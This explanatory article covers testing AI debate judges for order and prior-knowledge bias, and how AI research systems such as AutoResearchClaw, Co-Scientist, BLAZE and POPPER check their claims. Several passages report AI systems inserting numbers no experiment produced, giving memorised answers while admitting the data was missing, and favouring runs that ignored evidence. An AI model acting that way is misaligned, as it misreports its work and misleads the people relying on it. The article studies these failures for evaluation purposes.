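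Reversing the speaking order changed 22 verdicts. The user needs to judge the debates again in the original order to see how many verdicts change by chance. If only 6 change, order probably matters. In 18 of the 22 changes, the judge sided with the supporter only when it spoke last, and in the other 4 only when it spoke first, so the judge favours the last speaker. As a rule of thumb, the difference between the two counts is unlikely to be chance if it exceeds twice the square root of their total. Here the difference is 14 and the threshold is about 9. An even split of 11 and 11 would show no preference for either position, but the judge would still be unstable.

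Swapping the order of the two sides in a finished transcript works only if the debaters wrote simultaneously. If they took turns, the user has to rerun the debate with the other side first. As *When Order Matters* (2026) points out, rerunning it also changes what later speakers write, so a different verdict may reflect new arguments instead of judge bias.

A verdict that stays the same after the swap may still be wrong. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that stayed the same matched the reference answer 60% to 69% of the time, compared with 47% to 51% for those that changed. The researchers also used the judge's internal activity during a single judgement to predict which verdicts would change. A user with access to the model's internals could use such predictions to decide which debates to judge twice.

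The user deletes the abstract and every quotation and figure that the debaters took from it, so the right verdict for all 100 claims is "not enough evidence". For comparison, the judge also sees each claim alone.

| What the judge reads | Verdicts of "supported" or "refuted" |
|---|---|
| Claim alone | 30 of 100 |
| Claim and debate without evidence | 65 of 100 |

Both numbers should be close to zero. The first shows that the judge relies on prior knowledge for about 30 claims. The increase to 65 suggests that arguments without evidence persuade it on about 35 more. A user can also run the claim-alone test on the evaluators in an independent vote. A judge that always answers "not enough evidence" would pass both tests, so the user also has to check that it gives other verdicts when the evidence is present.

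One way to check the judge for bias is to compare its verdicts with and without the debate on, say, 200 claims with known labels. The judge reads each claim and its abstract, first without the debate and then with it. Each judgement should start in a fresh conversation, because Claude's results show how much a reminder of an earlier verdict can matter.

| | Right with debate | Wrong with debate |
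|---|---|---|
| Right without debate | 126 | 24 |
| Wrong without debate | 20 | 30 |

Accuracy falls from 75% to 73%. The debate corrects 40% of the wrong verdicts and overturns 16% of the right ones. That is a ratio of 2.5, and a judge that starts at 75% needs a ratio above 3 to improve. But the debate overturns only 4 more verdicts than it corrects. With 44 changed verdicts, the difference would have to be about 13 before the user could conclude that debate makes this judge worse.

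The overturned verdicts may still show a bias. If 21 of the 24 became "not enough evidence", the judge is probably falling back on the neutral verdict, and training it as He, Li and colleagues trained their moderator might help. If most of them went to the side that wrote more, a stricter word limit is the first thing to try.

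## How AI research systems check their own claims

Testing a judge for bias requires claims with known labels, but AI systems that do their own research produce claims nobody has labelled. Developers have therefore built panels, tournaments and automatic experiments into these systems to decide which claims to keep. Their papers show which designs are in use and where they fail, but seldom whether debate or voting is more accurate, because developers hardly ever run both on the same claims.

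### Who gives the verdict

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes from a research idea to a finished paper. After the system runs its experiments, an optimist agent points out strong findings, a skeptic challenges their statistical significance, and a methodologist checks whether the results are reproducible. A fourth agent, the synthesizer, separates supported claims from unsupported ones before the system starts writing. This resembles a debate between the optimist and the skeptic, with the synthesizer as judge and the methodologist as an extra adviser. A similar panel examines the hypotheses before the experiments.

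*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that proposes hypotheses for a scientist's research goal and ranks them in a tournament. A ranking agent compares hypotheses by simulating a scientific debate about them.

*Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes BLAZE, a system in which agents in academic roles discuss a hypothesis. BLAZE turns the disputes they cannot resolve into experiments.

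| System | Who gives the verdict | What the agents see | Test without the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | Synthesizer agent | Results of the system's own experiments | Paper quality fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10 |
| Co-Scientist | Ranking agent, with scientists guiding the system | Hypotheses and scientific literature | Ranking got worse and order bias increased |
| BLAZE | Agent acting as principal investigator, or a person | Papers, data, code and experiment logs | None |

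Outsiders often can't run the missing comparisons themselves. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### Removing the debate from AutoResearchClaw

Liu and colleagues ran AutoResearchClaw on ten machine-learning topics with and without its panels, keeping the best of three attempts at each topic. Without the panels, the average paper scored 1.37 points lower, a statistically significant drop, and the number of papers scoring at least 5 fell from three to one. But the test removed the hypothesis panel along with the results panel, so part of the loss may come from worse research questions. It also removed the panels' extra model calls, so three agents that assessed the results separately and voted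 might have done as well as the results panel. A score for a whole paper also doesn't show how many of its claims are correct.

A simple program protected the system against invented numbers. It stores every value the experiments produce and rejects a draft if the abstract or results contain a number it hasn't stored. When Liu and colleagues removed this program, the number of papers scoring at least 5 rose from three to five, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced. The results panel could not have caught these values, because it finishes before the system writes the paper.

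The program can't detect when a real measurement is uninformative. For one topic, the system compared ways of testing a statistical model on small datasets. In the fully automatic run, it measured exactly zero bias for all eight methods, so the experiment failed to distinguish them. The zeros were real measurements, so they passed the check, and the system completed a paper with no differences to compare. In another run, a person asked the system to check whether the methods produced different outcomes, and it then found differences.

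Across the ten topics, papers scored an average of 7.27 when a person helped at six important decisions and 4.03 when nobody did, with eight valid papers from each setup. This difference is more than twice the one from removing the debate, but the two tests are not directly comparable because the test of human help used single attempts.

### What a tournament measures

Co-Scientist gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. On the usual scale, a hypothesis rated *d* points above another should win with probability

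1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>),

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points. Over 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system kept working. This means that the ranking agent preferred later hypotheses to earlier ones, which isn't the same as later hypotheses being true more often. If the agent favours detailed proposals and the system adds detail with every revision, the ratings will rise anyway.

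Ding and colleagues likewise object that tournaments and debates in general amplify a language model's judgement but add no new kind of evidence. A tournament also only ranks hypotheses against each other, so the best of 50 unsupported hypotheses still finishes first, and no result corresponds to "not enough evidence".

Gottweis and colleagues report that the debate prompt significantly improved the ranking and made it less sensitive to order, but they give no figures in their summary of the test. Outside the tournament, experts who didn't know which system had produced each hypothesis gave Co-Scientist the highest ratings for novelty and impact on 11 biomedical problems. In the laboratory, some of the drugs it proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia killed cancer cells at realistic doses.

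These results are evidence that the system and the scientists who worked with it are effective together. To find out whether the ranking itself works, researchers would have to test some low-ranked hypotheses in the laboratory too, and compare the simulated debates with a vote among separate evaluators.

### Turning a dispute into an experiment

In BLAZE, the agents first assess a hypothesis separately. The skeptic, reviewer and editor then argue against it, and every objection must cite literature, data, methods or experiment records. If the existing evidence can't settle a dispute, other agents design an experiment whose result would depend on which side is right. For the drug claim, that would be a trial that counts deaths.

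Hypotheses must also pass six separate checks, including whether any result could refute them and whether the study is feasible. A high score on one check can't make up for failing another. This is stricter than averaging the agents' scores, which would let an exciting but untestable idea through.

BLAZE is so far a detailed design with a few worked cases. Yao and colleagues completed three analyses, mainly of how well the system keeps records and follows its own procedures. They state that these analyses do not establish any general gain in reliability or quality. None compares the discussion with separate assessments.

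### Feedback on finished papers

Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, tested debate on a task where people could judge the result. Researchers who had written 44 economics meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, each ranked three AI reports on their own paper by how useful the reports were for improving it. One report came from a single pass by a leading model, and the other two came from multi-agent debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. All three reports had a similar length and layout, and the researchers ranking them didn't know which was which.

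The authors preferred the single pass. The reported differences imply average ranks of about 1.6 for the single pass and 2.2 for each debate tool, where 1 is best. One of the debate tools used about thirty times as many tokens as the single pass.

Authors found the debate tool's feedback less useful than that of a far cheaper tool, but when Gemini judged the reports, it ranked the debate tool first. Self-preference can't explain this, because no Gemini model had written any of the reports. AI judges also almost always ranked the journal's real referee report last, while authors who remembered theirs usually ranked it first.

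The experiment measured usefulness to authors, who may not welcome a correct objection. It also didn't test combining comments from separate reviewers, so it compared debate with a single evaluator, not a vote.

### Do agents follow the evidence?

All these procedures assume that agents base their conclusions on the evidence they have. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined this assumption in more than 25,000 runs on tasks such as identifying ions in a solution or working out a molecule's structure.

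| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Ignoring results is not always a mistake, since an agent that starts with the right hypothesis has nothing to revise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models in the study, also did the labelling. Still, agents ignored results in 60% of runs even on tasks that depended on testing hypotheses.

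Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better *scaffolds*, the software that prompts a model and runs its tools, can't fix this. In their statistical analysis, scaffold choice accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, and the AI model's reasoning ability for 41.4%. But they compared only two scaffolds, each running a single agent, so they didn't test whether a skeptic or a panel would help. The Claude teams described earlier, however, checked their work less than single agents did.

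Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, ran a more direct test on newer models. They edited the data behind 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. In one version they removed the evidence for the right answer, and in another they reversed it to point to a different option. Their measure, *evidence-grounded accuracy*, counts a right answer only if the agent also reacts when the evidence is removed and follows it when it is reversed.

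| Agent | Score with the data | Score without any data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The agents often noticed that data was missing. One reported that the gene PECAM1 was not in the dataset and then gave PECAM1 as its answer, because it was "the only option left". When the evidence was gone, the Claude agents reported in 35% of runs that the question could not be answered from the data, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

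Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the problem. Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions with a meaningless code. The Claude agents' score without data fell from 87% to 27%, and the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data, but familiar names led them to rely on memory. A panel's designer could also give the drug a code name before evaluators read the abstract.

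Voting would not have revealed whether the agents had used the data. Two runs of the same agent on the unedited data gave the same answer 93% to 100% of the time, so a panel of copies would have been nearly unanimous either way.

AI judges given the original answer key and a summary of each analysis scored runs that ignored reversed evidence above runs that followed it nearly nine times in ten. Nobody had told them that the evidence had been edited, and the key still had the old answer. When Zhang and Li asked them to grade whether the answer followed from the data, they preferred the run that followed the evidence more than 70% of the time. A debate judge likewise needs to be told to assess the evidence, and should never be given a presumed answer to compare against.

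### Deciding by test

Experiments can decide some claims without a judge. POPPER, the system in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientific claims must face tests that could refute them. To check a claim such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2" (an immune signalling protein), POPPER tries to refute the *null hypothesis* that no such relation exists.

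A design agent proposes something that should hold if the null hypothesis is true, for example that ZAP70's activity doesn't correlate with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues. It sees the names of the available tables and columns but not the data, so it can't choose a test because it already knows the result. Another agent runs the test and reports a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no relation. POPPER converts each p-value *p* into an *e-value*,

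*e* = *κp*<sup>*κ*−1</sup>, with *κ* between 0 and 1,

and multiplies the e-values together. It accepts the claim once the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the highest false positive rate the user will tolerate. With *α* = 10%, the product must reach 10. The e-values below assume *κ* = 0.5, which reproduces the reported products.

| Test of the ZAP70 claim | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
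|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact between the proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlated activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Shared genetic variants in immune cells | No result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The final product matches the reported figure only if the failed test counted as 0.5, as the table assumes. The claim passes either way.

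If the null hypothesis is true, each e-value averages at most 1, so multiplying the e-values from successive tests is like repeatedly staking all one's money in a game with no expected gain. The product then has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10, however many tests the agent runs and whenever it stops. By contrast, an agent that runs five independent tests and accepts a claim if any p-value is below 0.1 would accept 41% of false claims (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>).

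Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's false positive rate by shuffling the columns of real datasets, which destroys any relation between them. With *α* at 10%, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the resulting false claims, and it detected 58% to 64% of true ones. In a small comparison, nine biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well as POPPER but took almost ten times as long. Shuffling makes the test easy, though, because false claims in actual research often come with a genuine correlation that has another cause, and shuffled data contain no such correlations.

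The guarantee also depends on whether each test is relevant to the claim, which a p-value does not measure. In POPPER, a language model screens each proposed test for relevance. When the researchers removed this screening, false positives on the interleukin-2 claims rose from 8% to 34%. The model approved 85% of proposed tests, slightly more than the 77% that three of the researchers approved. Judging whether a test is relevant to a claim is much like judging whether an abstract supports a claim, so a vote or a debate could be useful at this step.

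Limiting false positives to 10% doesn't limit the false discovery rate, the measure used in *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, to 10%. Suppose 200 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and POPPER accepts 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It then accepts 120 true claims and 80 false ones, so its false discovery rate is 40%. Huang and colleagues leave control of this rate to future work. POPPER's failure to accept a claim doesn't refute it, because the system misses about four in ten true claims.

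### Claims that tests leave open

POPPER has so far only reanalysed existing data. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that more analysis of the same data can't replace a new experiment. They gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first reported that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a *p*-value of 0.0006. The second estimated a rise of 0.005 points.

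The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% confidence interval, from a fall of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060, includes the first agent's estimate. But a judge who heard from only one agent would be misled, and the first agent's p-value means little if that agent tried many analyses and reported the best one. Debaters who can analyse data should therefore have to disclose every analysis they ran.

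Alternatively, many agents can analyse the data separately, without being told what to find. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) did this with ten published studies in business and economics, at tens of dollars per study. Some findings were more robust than others, and most disagreement came from a few identifiable choices in the analysis. The procedure resembles an independent vote, but the spread of results is useful as well as the majority result. Each family of models had its own consistent style of analysis, so using copies of one model would probably understate the spread.

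A claim that predicts new data correctly may still give the wrong explanation, so a test of predictions shouldn't count as a test of mechanism. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, had agents infer physical laws in simulated worlds where the familiar laws were slightly wrong. In five worlds with altered drag, every law the agents proposed predicted new data well enough to pass, but only one was the right law. With altered gravity, agents found the right law in four of five worlds, but only one proposed law passed the prediction test. These results are early, with 22 of 60 planned trials scored.

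| Claim | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| The numbers in a paper match the experiment's records | An automatic comparison |
| A gene's activity correlates with a protein's | A statistical test on data the agent hasn't seen |
| A drug lowers mortality | A large randomised trial |
| An abstract supports the claim that a drug lowers mortality | Argument or votes |
| A hypothesis is new and important | Argument or votes |

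Some tests are possible but too slow or expensive to run for every claim. Suppose 2.0% of patients die during a trial without the drug and 1.6% die with it. A trial would need about 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial in the drug example had 60 in total. Until someone runs the larger trial, researchers can only argue or vote about what the existing studies imply.
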